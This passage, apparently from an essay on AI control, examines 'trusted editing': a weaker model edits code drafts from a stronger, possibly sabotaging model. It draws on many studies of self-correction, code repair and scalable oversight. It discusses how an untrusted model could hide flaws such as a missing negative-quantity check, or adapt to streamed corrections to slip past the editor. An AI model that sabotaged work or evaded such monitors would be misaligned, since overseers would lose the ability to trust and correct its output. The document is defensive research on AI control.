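Good detection isn't enough either, because it helps only as far as the model can replace a bad draft with a better one. In an experiment in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models answered multiple-choice questions and then learned which of their answers were wrong, but not what the right answers were. Compared with ordinary self-revision, this perfect detection raised accuracy by 7.4 points for GPT-4o but by only 1.1 for DeepSeek-R1.

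### Delay and computation

Editing and deciding what to edit also take time. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for the delay that a safety check adds to a chatbot's answer. If one check takes time D, checking the finished answer once adds D, while pausing to check after each of M sentences adds M × D. The system can also check each sentence while the model writes the next one. If writing a sentence takes longer than checking it, only the last check adds delay. In the paper's tests, the average answer had 160 tokens (words or parts of words) in 16 pieces, and a check took 36 milliseconds. One check at the end therefore adds 0.036 seconds, and pausing after every piece adds 0.58 seconds. Checking in parallel adds only 0.036 seconds, provided the model writes fewer than about 280 tokens per second.

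A check this fast can't involve much reasoning. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) points out that a checker that writes out its reasoning takes longer the more it writes, while one that reads the answer and returns a single probability does the same amount of work on every case. The paper favours the second kind on the grounds that the evidence of harm is usually in the response itself. This is plausible for insults or instructions for a crime, but less so for the invoice function, where the evidence is a missing line.

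Editing is harder than checking to do while the draft is still being written. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker that classifies every token as it appears, so that a system can interrupt a harmful answer halfway. An editor usually needs the whole draft, because the check for negative quantities might be in the last line. If the editor writes 200 tokens per second, rewriting an answer of 160 tokens takes 0.8 seconds. If every draft gets a 36-millisecond check and a tenth of them are edited, the average delay is 0.036 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.116 seconds, compared with 0.8 for editing everything. But one user in ten still waits for the full rewrite, and nobody can read the answer as it is written, because the system has to hold it back until the score is known. This hardly matters for code, but people would notice it in a conversation.

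As Zhang notes, the saving in computation disappears if the system generates the revision before choosing between it and the original. A trusted model that edits every draft but releases the edit only if it found something serious may therefore preserve more quality than one that releases every edit, but it uses just as much computation.

Further rounds of editing multiply the time taken. Welleck and colleagues measured 0.2 seconds per sentence for their first model alone and 0.8 seconds with up to three corrections. Extra rounds can also soon stop improving the output, or even make it worse. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models repeated self-correction with two rates, equivalent to c and 1 − γ, that stay the same in every round. Under that assumption, quality moves towards c / (c + γ) wherever it starts. If c and γ are both 15%, the limit is 50%,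 so drafts that start at 80% fall to 71% after one edit, 64.7% after two and about 60% after three.

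## How much of the stronger model's quality an edit keeps

The last section's example assumed a retained share of 0.7. Several research groups have measured a similar quantity by having a small model correct a larger one. Much of this work dates from 2022 to 2024, and its large models, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, are far weaker than today's. The scores are therefore out of date, but the change in quality from draft to edit is still informative. None of the researchers suspected the larger model of sabotage. They mostly wanted to improve models that they could reach only through a company's interface or that would have cost too much to retrain.

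### Better drafts, slightly better results

In *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*, Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023) trained LMCor, a corrector with 250 million parameters, to rewrite drafts from much larger models. In most of their tests the larger model was Google's PaLM, whose biggest version has 540 billion parameters. PaLM read a task description and a few worked examples, then wrote five drafts. The corrector read the original task and all five drafts and wrote the final answer. The researchers trained it on ordinary training data, such as faulty sentences paired with correct ones, with PaLM's drafts added. A second version read only one draft, which is the basic case in trusted editing.

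The most useful results come from grammar correction, where a model has to fix a sentence with as few changes as possible. The score runs to 100 and penalises wrong changes more than missed mistakes. The researchers trained the corrector once, on drafts from the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, then used it to edit drafts from three versions of PaLM. They also trained a model of the same size as the corrector to do the task without drafts, and it scored 59.38.

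| Model that wrote the drafts | Its own score | After editing, one draft | After editing, five drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 48.62 | 61.40 | 61.89 |
| PaLM 62B | 59.92 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| PaLM 540B | 65.37 | 63.55 | 65.16 |

The first two rows show large or moderate gains, but the drafting model was not clearly better than the small model alone in either row. Trusted editing is meant for cases like the last row, where the edit made the result worse. With one draft, the retained share is (63.55 − 59.38) / (65.37 − 59.38), or about 0.70. With five drafts it is about 0.96, partly because one draft is often right where another is wrong.

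The other rows make the retained share of 0.70 less impressive. PaLM 540B's drafts scored almost 17 points higher than PaLM 8B's, but the edited versions of single drafts differed by only about two points. Editing the worst drafts was enough to get about half of the edited score's lead over the small model. Moving from the 62B to the 540B version improved the drafts by 5.45 points and the edited results by 1.07, about a fifth as much. With five drafts, the edited results improved about half as much as the drafts did. A developer who switches to a better untrusted model and keeps the old editor might therefore see little of the improvement. Retraining the editor on the new model's drafts would probably help, since this one had learned how far to rely on drafts of 62B quality.

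The same thing happened when Vernikos and colleagues changed the worked examples in PaLM's prompt. The drafts scored 59.9, 58.9 and 56.2 with three different sets of examples, while the edited versions scored 62.5, 62.3 and 62.9. The paper counts this stability as an advantage because people don't have to search for the best prompt. In trusted editing, an editor whose results hardly depend on the draft gives some protection against bad drafts, but it also makes little use of good ones.

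### When the drafts get in the way

On summarisation, the small model did better without PaLM's help. The task was to condense an article into one sentence, and the score counted how many pairs of neighbouring words the summary shared with a human-written one. The small model alone scored 16.98, and PaLM 62B, given one worked example, scored 10.50. The corrector had the same article as the small model plus five draft summaries from PaLM, and it scored 16.50, so the drafts seem to have been a distraction.

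Vernikos and colleagues suspected that the drafts were too poor. To test this, they trained another corrector on drafts from Pegasus, a model built for summarising. Pegasus's drafts scored 23.88 before editing and 23.78 after, while three other measures rose slightly. This corrector did almost no damage to good drafts, perhaps because it had learned from drafts of that quality.

The other two tasks were describing restaurants from a list of facts and translating English into German. In both, the edited text beat the larger model's drafts and the small model alone. In translation, the drafts scored 17.32 on a standard measure of overlap with a human translation, the small model 23.32, and the corrector with five drafts 25.15. But the larger model was weaker by that measure despite its size, because the small model had trained on 200,000 translated sentences and the larger one had seen only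 five examples.

### How many good drafts an edit spoils

Welleck and colleagues report better results, even though their larger model was far better at the task than the small one. Their 1.3-billion-parameter corrector edited the output of GPT-3, which has an estimated 175 billion parameters. The models solved arithmetic word problems by writing short Python programs. The corrector learned from pairs of programs for the same problem, one wrong and one right. The training favoured pairs of similar programs, so the corrector learned to make small repairs. In one example, a program gave an answer in minutes when the question asked for hours, and the corrector added a division by 60.

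An instruction-following version of GPT-3 solved 84.9% of a mixed set of easier problems, and editing raised this to 90.9%. On a harder set, editing raised the share solved from 36.8% to 45.0%. The small model alone solved 49.0% and 8.6%, so the edited programs solved more problems than either model's own programs. The corrector had been trained on a small model's mistakes. Training it on GPT-3's mistakes instead raised the results slightly, to 92.75% and 45.9%.

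These gains depend on having the correct answers, which no real system has. The researchers used them to find GPT-3's wrong programs and had the corrector edit only those, so it couldn't spoil a right one. It repaired about 40% of the wrong programs on the easier set and 13% on the harder one.

Other results in the same paper give a rough idea of what would happen without the answers. When the corrector edited a small model's programs, editing all of them gave lower scores than editing only the wrong ones, by 4.7 points on the easier set and 3.0 on the harder one. These differences imply that the corrector broke about 10% of the right programs on the easier set and 35% on the harder one. If it broke GPT-3's right programs at the same rates, editing everything would lower GPT-3's score from 84.9% to about 83% on the easier set and from 36.8% to about 32% on the harder one. This is only a rough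 estimate, because GPT-3's programs may be easier or harder to break, but it suggests that the corrector could make GPT-3's output worse without the answers to show which programs are already right.

*FactCorrector*, from January 2026, is designed to identify which parts of an answer to leave alone. It splits the answer into single claims and searches the web for evidence about each one. It then calculates how likely each claim is to be true, treating claims below 50% as false and those at exactly 50% as unverified. An editor model rewrites the answer using a list of the doubtful claims and the evidence against them. The system keeps the new version only if a larger share of its claims is supported, and it can repeat the process. Most of the editors in the paper were large models, some at least as capable as the models that wrote the drafts, so the results probably overstate how carefully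 a weaker model would edit.

One test had models edit 100 true claims, so any change of meaning was unnecessary. Another model judged that the meaning stayed the same in 87% of the claims edited by Mixtral 8x22B, 78% of those edited by IBM's Granite 4.0 Small and 60% of those edited by Llama 3.3 70B. When the models corrected the claims from memory, without evidence, the figures fell to 30%, 17% and 17%. Some of those changes may have been harmless additions, but models clearly tend to make changes when told to correct something. A trusted model editing the invoice function is closer to a model correcting claims from memory, because no website can confirm the shop's discount rule.

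Editing again carried the most risk when the drafts were already good. On history questions, Llama 3.3 70B's answers started out about 89% accurate or better. The full method maintained or slightly improved that accuracy, while most of the rival methods reduced it. The largest loss, roughly equivalent to a fall from 90% to 55%, came when gpt-oss-120b corrected the answers from memory.

People also checked 30 answers that the full method had edited. On average, each draft contained 2.3 false claims and 4.4 true ones. The edit corrected 67% of the false claims but failed to preserve 28% of the true ones, so it repaired about 1.5 claims and lost 1.2 per answer. The automatic scores were much more favorable. On the same collection of questions, the share of claims with support rose from 78% to 97% when Llama 3.3 70B did the editing. But deleting a true claim barely changes that share as long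 as the remaining claims have support. The program that calculated the share had also guided the edits.

### What the judges preferred

Ji and colleagues tested a small editor, Aligner, on conversation, where there is often no single right answer. They collected answers to about 27,000 questions from a range of open models. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators then revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest, leaving alone those that already met the standard. The researchers trained Aligner first to copy answers, then on 50,000 sets of question, answer and correction. They tested versions with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using each on 11 models, including GPT-4, without retraining it.

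A judge compared each edited answer with the original, and the reported percentage is the edited answers' wins minus their losses, divided by all comparisons. The 2-billion-parameter version of Aligner scored 8.0% for helpfulness and 28.6% for harmlessness when it edited GPT-4's answers to BeaverTails, a set of questions on harmful topics. With no ties, 8.0% would mean that the judge preferred the edited answer 54 times out of 100 and the original 46 times. The score doesn't measure how much more helpful the answers became. These results can't show what share of the stronger model's quality the edits kept, because the judge never compared the edited answers with what Aligner would have written alone.

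Even the average gain in helpfulness is unclear. For the 7-billion-parameter version, it is 68.9% in the paper's abstract but 21.9% in the results section. The higher figure matches the average of two tests, on empathy and on reasoning about dialogues, while the lower one matches the average of the two tests labeled "helpful" in the paper's main table. The lower figure is the better guide to helpfulness on sensitive questions.

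Only six of the 231 comparisons in that table are negative, but several involve the stronger models. The 7-billion-parameter version made Llama 2 70B's answers less helpful on one set of harmful questions, with a score of −6.6%. All three versions lowered GPT-4's score for truthfulness, by 0.2% to 1.2%.

Aligner changed GPT-4's results on mathematics and programming very little. The 7-billion-parameter version improved them by 0.1% and 1.9%, compared with 9.4% and 4.7% for Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model. Ji and colleagues explain that Aligner tends to copy the original answer when a question is unlike those it trained on. Copying preserves GPT-4's skill almost perfectly, but keeping most of the quality of its code is useful only if the editor also removes harmful flaws.

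Length may explain part of the preference for edited answers, but it is probably not the main explanation. Aligner made GPT-4's answers about 60% longer on average and more than tripled the length of Claude 2's, which also showed some of the largest gains in helpfulness. But it shortened Llama 2 70B's answers by about a quarter, and the judge still usually preferred the edited versions. GPT-4 did most of the judging, and when people compared some of the answers without knowing which were edited, their verdicts were close to GPT-4's.

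The paper also compares Aligner with asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer, which resembles sending a suspicious draft back to the untrusted model. GPT-4's revisions of its own answers scored 26.6% for helpfulness and 15.3% for harmlessness, while edits by the 7-billion-parameter Aligner scored 17.5% and 26.9%. This suggests that the stronger model's revisions are more helpful but less safe than the small editor's. However, Aligner had trained on examples of safe answers and GPT-4 had only a prompt, so the difference in safety may come from training.

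Another experiment suggests that a developer could adjust how much an editor changes. Ji and colleagues found a pattern in Aligner's internal activity that corresponded to the amount of correction. Strengthening or weakening this pattern moved the edits almost steadily between copying the draft and rewriting most of it. A trusted editor with such a control could make small changes to mildly suspicious drafts and rewrite more of the most suspicious ones. However, Ji and colleagues measured only how much the text changed, and a larger change isn't necessarily a safer one.

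### Correcting one sentence at a time

An editor that rewrites a finished draft has to do any new reasoning itself. In *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the stronger model instead writes one sentence at a time. The small model copies or rewrites each sentence, and the stronger model continues from the result as if it were its own. If the small model fixes a wrong step early in a calculation, the stronger model can continue the calculation from the corrected step.

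In mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter editor raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on problems from the three easiest levels of a standard test. An editor made from Llama 3 70B itself raised it by 3.6 points after 15 rounds, with one sentence written and corrected in each round. Because an editor about nine times smaller did nearly as well, most of the skill in the final answers presumably comes from the model being corrected. This is encouraging for trusted editing, where the editor has to be the weaker model.

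The results for conversation vary much more. The score is wins minus losses, as in Aligner, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows a 2-billion-parameter editor paired with Llama 2 70B.

| Rounds of correction | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | −29.2% |
| 3 | 76.1% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 62.7% | −13.0% |
| 7 | 41.2% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 9.9% | 22.2% |

The figures in the paper's abstract, 41.2% for helpfulness and 36.0% for harmlessness, both come from the seventh round, which had the best harmlessness score. In most of the earlier rounds, the judge found the corrected answers more harmful than the originals. Lou and colleagues blame the fluctuations on an unstable evaluation method, and the later fall in helpfulness on answers that became too wordy. Because the scores vary so much between rounds, a developer would need to fix the number of rounds in advance and test that choice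 on new questions before relying on any of these figures.

Correcting one sentence at a time also shortens the wait, because the system can show each sentence as soon as the editor finishes it. The first words reached the user about ten times sooner than with Aligner, which would remove much of the delay in conversation.

However, the method has two drawbacks when the stronger model is not fully trusted. The stronger model receives every correction while it is still writing, so it can work out what the editor catches and adapt the rest of the answer. The editor also has only the part written so far. Each line of the invoice function looks fine by itself, and the missing check for negative quantities becomes apparent only once the function is complete. A developer would probably have to add a final edit of the whole draft, which would bring back the delay.

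### What the editors had to learn first

Most of the successful small editors were trained for the task on thousands of examples. In the grammar experiments by Vernikos and colleagues, a corrector trained on only 1,000 examples made PaLM's drafts worse. With 10,000 examples, its output was roughly as good as the unedited drafts, and it improved them only with more examples from the full set of 60,000. A company could collect that many corrected sentences more easily than that many repaired billing programs, and an editor meant for general use would need examples of nearly everything people ask for.

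A larger editor learns more but gains less from the drafts. When the researchers replaced the 250-million-parameter corrector with an 11-billion-parameter one, the corrector's lead over a same-sized model without drafts shrank from 3 points to 0.5. The 11-billion-parameter model alone was already better at grammar than PaLM 62B, so a developer might as well use a trusted model of that size by itself.

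*FactCorrector* tests a smaller editor with 5 billion parameters, trained on about 14,000 answers that the full method had corrected. It made answers more accurate in a single step, without a separate search for evidence, but usually by less than the full method did. Its gain was nearly as large as the full method's when Llama 3.3 70B scored the answers, but less than a quarter as large when gpt-oss-120b did. On questions from other sources, the gains were smaller still.

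The source of the training examples matters more when trust is at issue. GPT-4 and other large models wrote many of the corrections that Aligner learned from, and large models also wrote those for Stream Aligner. If the developer doesn't trust such models to write code for the shop, training the editor on their corrections is risky, because the editor could learn to accept the flaws it is supposed to remove. People wrote about 27% of Aligner's corrections, and a developer could use only human-written ones, but they are slow and expensive to produce.

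Most of the mistakes in the training examples were unintentional, such as wrong units and unhelpful replies. The researchers behind *FactCorrector* had a model deliberately write about half of the wrong answers that their smaller editor learned to correct, but these were false statements of fact, which are easier to check than a flaw hidden in a program. An experiment by Welleck and colleagues on offensive language comes closer to testing the removal of harmful content. They trained a version of GPT-2 to edit GPT-3's continuations of ordinary text. For each opening, they generated 25 continuations and recorded the score of the most offensive one, on a scale from 0 to 1. With editing, the average of these highest scores fell from 0.18 to 0.03. In a related test where GPT-2 wrote the drafts, the edited text remained almost as fluent, though slightly less varied.

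That result is impressive for such a small editor, but the program that scored the edited text had also selected the training examples, so the editor learned to write text that this particular program scored well. Offensive words are also visible in the text, so an editor can learn to spot them from many examples, but a model trying to sabotage the shop could choose a flaw that the editor had never seen.

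## Can a weaker model mend what it could not have written?

An editor that has never met a particular flaw can still remove it by working out what the code ought to do. Trusted editing depends on this being possible even when the editor could not have written the code itself. The argument for it has three premises:

- Finding a flaw takes less ability than producing the work.
- Mending a flaw, once someone has found it, also takes less ability.
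- The editor can tell which parts of the work to leave alone.

All three hold when a proofreader corrects a misspelt name in a brilliant novel. They hold less well when the flaw is a hole in the plot. A proofreader can also make the book worse by "correcting" a character's dialect.

The premises also determine the rates in the earlier arithmetic. The correction rate c is the chance that the editor finds a flaw, multiplied by the chance that it fixes a flaw it has found. If both chances are 60%, c is 36%. If four drafts in five are good, as in the earlier example, spoiling 9% of the good ones cancels this editor's gain.

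### Finding the flaw

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that people can usually judge an AI's answer faster and more easily than they can write an ideal one. Much of the training of chatbots relies on this. With the invoice function, even someone who can't program can see that a total of −60 is wrong, but only if they first think of entering −3. McAleese and colleagues expect the advantage to disappear as models improve, because even experienced experts will no longer be able to assess the answers reliably.

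There is some evidence that a separate editor would notice more than the draft's author. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave language models the same mistake in two different places. In one version the user's message contained it, for instance the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the claim stood in the model's own reply, and the model continued writing from there. Everything else in the conversation was the same. Tsui calls the difference a "blind spot" and calculates it as

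1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the mistake in the user's message),

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer. A model that recovers from 80% of the mistakes in a user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply would have a blind spot of 0.65. The average for 14 open models was 64.5%, on mistakes that ranged from trivial sums to problems with many steps.

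The models corrected the same mistakes when those mistakes came from the user, so lack of knowledge can't explain the gap. Tsui blames the training conversations, which rarely show anyone correcting themselves. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

This favours using a second model over asking the untrusted model to check its own draft, because the editor receives the draft as someone else's text. It also means that a second check should probably start in a fresh conversation, because any mistakes the editor introduced while rebuilding a function are in its own text.

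However, Tsui compared each model with itself, which doesn't show that a weaker model can find a stronger one's mistakes. A second copy of the untrusted model would have the same advantage as the editor. Models that reason step by step before answering had little or no blind spot, and an untrusted model is likely to be one of them. The main result also comes from planted mistakes. When Tsui showed models real mistakes they had made and left uncorrected, but presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, so changing the apparent author made no difference for the great majority of these mistakes.

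*Variation in Verification* (2025) studies a situation closer to trusted editing. In its experiments, 15 models each checked solutions by 15 models of different strengths, and stronger models' wrong answers were harder to reject. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their mistakes easier to spot. Strong models tended to make a mistake early on, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the result looked sound. The invoice function has this kind of flaw, since it handles every positive quantity correctly and contains no contradictions.

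McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of these bugs than paid reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. But GPT-4 was one of the strongest models of its time, so the study did not test a weak model on a stronger one's work.

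In the study, larger critics missed fewer bugs, but training mattered too. By a rough extrapolation, an ordinary model would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to miss as few bugs as the specially trained critic. Special training could therefore partly make up for an editor's small size. But small models struggled even to tell whether code contained an inserted bug. Most of the code was also very short, and the study didn't look at bugs spread over many lines.

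### Mending it

After the editor or a failed test finds a flaw, a model still has to fix it. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) studied this stage in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* by separating diagnosis from repair. A model writes a program and a computer runs it on a set of tests. If a test fails, one model explains in a few sentences what is wrong, and a model then rewrites the program using that explanation.

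One experiment used 40 programs by GPT-4 that had failed their tests. GPT-4 tried to repair them using either its own explanations or those of human programmers. The table shows the percentage of repairs that passed all the tests.

| Difficulty of the problem | With GPT-4's explanation | With a programmer's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.64 | 62.21 |
| Job interview | 19.33 | 45.67 |
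| Competition | 3.67 | 14.67 |
| All | 33.30 | 52.60 |

GPT-4 could fix many more programs when programmers explained what was wrong than when it relied on its own explanations. Its explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. The programmers also sometimes wrote that they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

Weaker models gained in the same way. GPT-3.5 repaired more programs with GPT-4's explanations than with its own, and Code Llama did better with explanations from either GPT model than with its own. This supports the premise that repairing a program takes less ability than writing one, as long as the diagnosis comes from another source. In trusted editing, though, the obvious source is the untrusted model, which may have sabotaged the draft and so can't be relied on to explain what is wrong with it. A person could write the explanations,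 but only for a small number of drafts.

Even with a good explanation, about 85% of repairs on the hardest problems failed. Olausson and colleagues also found that success at repairing correlated with success at writing. The problems a model could repair were largely those it had a good chance of solving with a fresh attempt. This suggests that an editor may struggle to mend work it could not have produced.

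*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) repeated this kind of test with seven newer models, released in 2024 and 2025, on 164 short Python problems. Each model had up to four chances to repair its own program and saw the error message each time. Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 billion parameters, repaired 29.6% of the programs it had got wrong, while Llama 3.3 70B repaired 60.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.7%. The gap in repair skill between the two Llama models is probably wider than these figures suggest, because the larger one failed on only half as many problems and those were presumably the harder ones. A model that is better at writing programs isn't always better at repairing them. Qwen3 32B solved the most problems at the first attempt but repaired only 8 of its 20 failures.

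In Arimbur's tests, the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better by starting again than by repairing a program. It solved 79.9% of the problems with five separate attempts and 76.8% with repairs, the opposite of what we would expect if mending were easier than writing. For the three larger models in this comparison, repairing was at least as good as starting again. The separate attempts used a setting that makes a model's output more varied, which may account for part of the difference, but it seems that a model has to be fairly capable before an error message helps it more than a fresh start.

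The kind of flaw also matters. Models repaired about 77% of errors where the program used an undefined name, since the error message includes the name. They repaired only about 45% of errors where the program ran but gave a wrong result. The invoice function is harder still, because it produces no error message unless somebody has written a test with a negative quantity.

A developer can improve a small editor's chances without making it bigger. In *How Small is Enough?* (2025), GPT-Neo models fixed 2 short Python programs at 125 million parameters and only 6 at 2.7 billion. Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on code, fixed 37 bugs where Llama 2 fixed 23. *DebugRepair* (2026) gives models evidence from running the faulty program. With this evidence, a 7-billion-parameter coding model fixed 141 bugs, 30 more than it had without it and close to the number the much larger GPT-3.5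 fixed unaided. Such evidence is especially suitable for trusted editing because the editor doesn't have to rely on the untrusted model's account of the code.

Written advice is riskier. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) reports that an analysis of the error enabled Code Llama to fix 51 bugs that it had failed to fix without one. In another case, DeepSeek-Coder followed a wrong analysis and missed a repair that it might otherwise have made. The study also found that doubling a coding model's size brought less than proportional gains, and that small models fixed some bugs that larger ones missed.

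Most of these programs were short exercises. *Defects4C* (2025) tested models on faults from real C and C++ software, and the results were much worse. Models that could try again after a failed repair fixed only about 27 of 248 ordinary bugs (10.88%) and 7 of 102 security flaws (6.86%). The models tested included GPT-4 and Code Llama, and newer ones would surely do better. Still, an editor several years behind the best models may perform closer to these results than to those on short exercises.

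These studies also don't measure a selection effect. In most of them, a model repaired its own mistakes or those in existing code, whereas a trusted editor repairs code from a stronger model that has already avoided the easy mistakes. The editor's success rate on its own failed programs is therefore likely to overstate how many of the untrusted model's flaws it could fix.

### Leaving the rest alone

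Tests of code repair usually pass or fail a program regardless of how much of it the model rewrote. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures the rewriting separately. In its main test, the model gets a previously working program with up to four one-line mistakes added and is told to fix it with as few changes as possible. The precision score is the share of the model's changes that the repair needed, with some tolerance for repairs that take a few extra lines.

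| Model | Programs that pass after editing (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0 | 45.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3 | 65.8 |

On average, about 60% of GPT-5.1-Codex's changes were unnecessary, despite the instruction. The four other models tested had precision between 48% and 57%, all below 72%. The benchmark leaves out programs that nearly every model repaired perfectly, so the figures for ordinary code would be higher. But precision fell as programs grew longer, which suggests that edits to a 600-line billing program would be less precise. When models could run the tests and try again, more programs passed, but the edits were no more precise.

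Unnecessary changes aren't always bad. Most of the edited programs passed, so the new lines generally worked, and a suspicious developer might even welcome them because each one replaces a line by the untrusted model. But an editor that rewrites half the program must be able to write that half itself. GPT-5.1-Codex can do this because it is a strong programmer. A weaker editor with the same habit would lose the advantage of mending over writing, because it would be attempting a writing task beyond its ability instead of a repair it could manage.

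In the table, DeepSeek's model repaired the most programs but made some of the least precise edits, while Qwen3-Coder repaired fewer but changed much less code unnecessarily. Precision is therefore partly separate from capability, and a developer could choose an editor for its precision.

Precision doesn't measure how often an edit breaks something. In Reitich's test, Llama 3.2 broke about 8% of its own working programs. Even that rate would cancel nearly all the gain from the editor with a correction rate of 36%.

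Some of this damage comes from trying to fix flaws that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that critics which caught more real bugs also reported more nonexistent ones and made more trivial complaints. They could adjust this balance by making the critiques longer or shorter, but they didn't know which setting was best. When a programmer reviewed the critic's comments before passing them on, the two together reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic alone and caught a similar number of real ones. An editor working without a person has nobody to reject its false alarms, so it changes the code in response to them.

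*CriticAL* (2024) illustrates this with statistical models. In one example, the model was missing one relevant factor, "floor". When a language model criticised it freely, the revision added factors that didn't belong, such as county and soil. CriticAL first turns each criticism into a statistic and checks it against the data, which led to fewer and better-aimed changes.

A trusted editor could follow a similar rule and change a line only after showing an input on which the program goes wrong. For the invoice function, that input is a quantity of −3. To change the 100 lines of the billing program that share out a discount, the editor would have to produce an invoice with a wrong total. Those lines are correct, so it would find none and leave them in place. The rule protects good code that the editor doesn't understand, but it also protects a harmful line if the editor can't think of the input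 that triggers it.

### How far behind the editor can be

Whether a model is too weak to edit depends on the draft as well as the gap. Tsui's results include two models of different sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that had both learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. When the mistake was in the user's message, they recovered from it this often:

| Kind of mistake | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
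|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a trivial question | 90.6% | 95.8% |
| A planted error in a school maths problem | 69.2% | 88.9% |
| A real model's error in a harder maths problem | 49.1% | 62.5% |

Model size made little difference for obvious mistakes, but much more when the model had to follow a chain of reasoning. On the hardest problems, the smaller model recovered less than half the time.

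The gap between the models matters more if the stronger one is working against the weaker one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from achieving its goal, and fitted curves to the results. They expressed the gap between the players in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, people comparing the two models' answers would prefer the weaker model's answer about one time in 11.

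The overseer's estimated chance of success at that gap was 51.7% in a game of debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, and 10.0% and 9.4% in the other two. A judge who guesses at random wins half of the debates, so even the highest figure is close to chance. The estimates already assume the overseer can work through a chain of intermediate models where that helps, and they fall further as the opponent gets stronger. They come from simple games and extrapolated curves, so the exact percentages mean little for code. They also don't cover honest mistakes, which the stronger model isn't trying to hide.

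A developer can narrow the gap in ability between the two models by using a stronger editor, but will have less reason to trust it, since an editor is trusted partly because it can't do very much. If the developer keeps the old editor, the gap widens with every new untrusted model. The small grammar corrector that made the strongest PaLM's sentences worse is a mild example, since the task was easy and nobody was trying to hide anything.

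### Where the premises hold

The case for editing is strongest when the work is short, the flaw is in one place and a test can expose it. The invoice function meets all three conditions once somebody has written a test with a negative quantity. An editor that would have forgotten the check in its own version can still add it, because the failed test reveals the flaw and the fix takes one line. The other tests then show whether the edit has broken anything.

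All three premises can fail for the 100 lines of the billing program. If the editor can't determine why the code moves spare cents around, it can't distinguish a correct rule from theft. If a person tells it that the refunds are a cent short, it may still be unable to fix the rule without making other totals wrong. It also has no good way to decide which lines to keep.

Other cases fall in between, because the premises can fail separately. If the draft uses last year's tax rate, an editor without the current rate won't notice the error, but one that has it can easily fix the line. If a program takes an hour to produce an invoice, any editor can see that something is wrong, but fixing it may require a different design that only the stronger model could devise.

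Developers can move some work into the easier category before editing starts. They can ask for a long program as separate small functions, give the editor the tax table and the refund policy, and have a person or the trusted model write the tests, since the untrusted model's tests are as suspect as its code. Olausson and colleagues point out that real software projects often have incomplete specifications, distant parts of the code that depend on each other, and no tests for individual pieces. Preparing such work may take more effort than the editing saves, and it may be better to send the draft to a person or accept the trusted model's simpler program.

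## Which flaws survive an edit

Even an editor that is good enough for the task will leave some flaws in a draft. Suppose you write a plan for a holiday and a friend checks it. The plan can still go wrong in five ways:

- An unnoticed flaw: the plan has the train leaving at 6:15 when it really leaves at 16:15. Your friend reads the line and finds nothing odd about it.
- A half-mended flaw: your friend notices that the trip starts on Saturday, not Friday, and corrects the date of the flight but not the date of the hotel.
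- An omission: one of you needs a visa, and the plan doesn't mention it.
- A clash: the plane lands at 14:00 and the ferry leaves at 14:30 from a port an hour away. Each booking is fine by itself.
- A new flaw: your friend changes "Sydney, Nova Scotia" to "Sydney, Australia".

The shop's software can have all of these flaws. The missing check for negative quantities is an omission. If the editor adds the check to the checkout but not to the page where customers change an existing order, the flaw is half-mended. Two functions clash if one records returns as negative quantities and the other rejects negative quantities, though either rule would be sensible alone. If the editor loses the spare cent while simplifying the discount code, it introduces a new flaw. The survival rate covers only flaws that were already in the draft, so a developer has to count new ones separately.

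### What human editors leave in a machine's translation

Researchers have studied which errors translators miss when they edit machine drafts. Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, looked at whether students correct fewer errors when the draft reads more fluently. At a Japanese university, 28 students majoring in English corrected Google's Japanese translation of a 486-word passage about Steve Jobs. Yamada compared them with 43 similar students who had corrected an older, clumsier Google translation of the same passage for a 2014 study.

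| | Older draft | Newer draft |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Average number left after editing | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Share corrected | 77.7% | 68% |

The newer, better draft led to a better final text, although the students corrected a smaller share of its errors. The smaller share is weak evidence, because the newer draft had only ten major errors, so the gap amounts to about one error per student. Yamada concludes that the difference in correction rates is not significant.

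The experiment resembles trusted editing in that the editors may have been weaker than the author of the draft. Yamada cites a report that such translation systems could score 900 or more on a standard test of English, on which the students averaged about 800.

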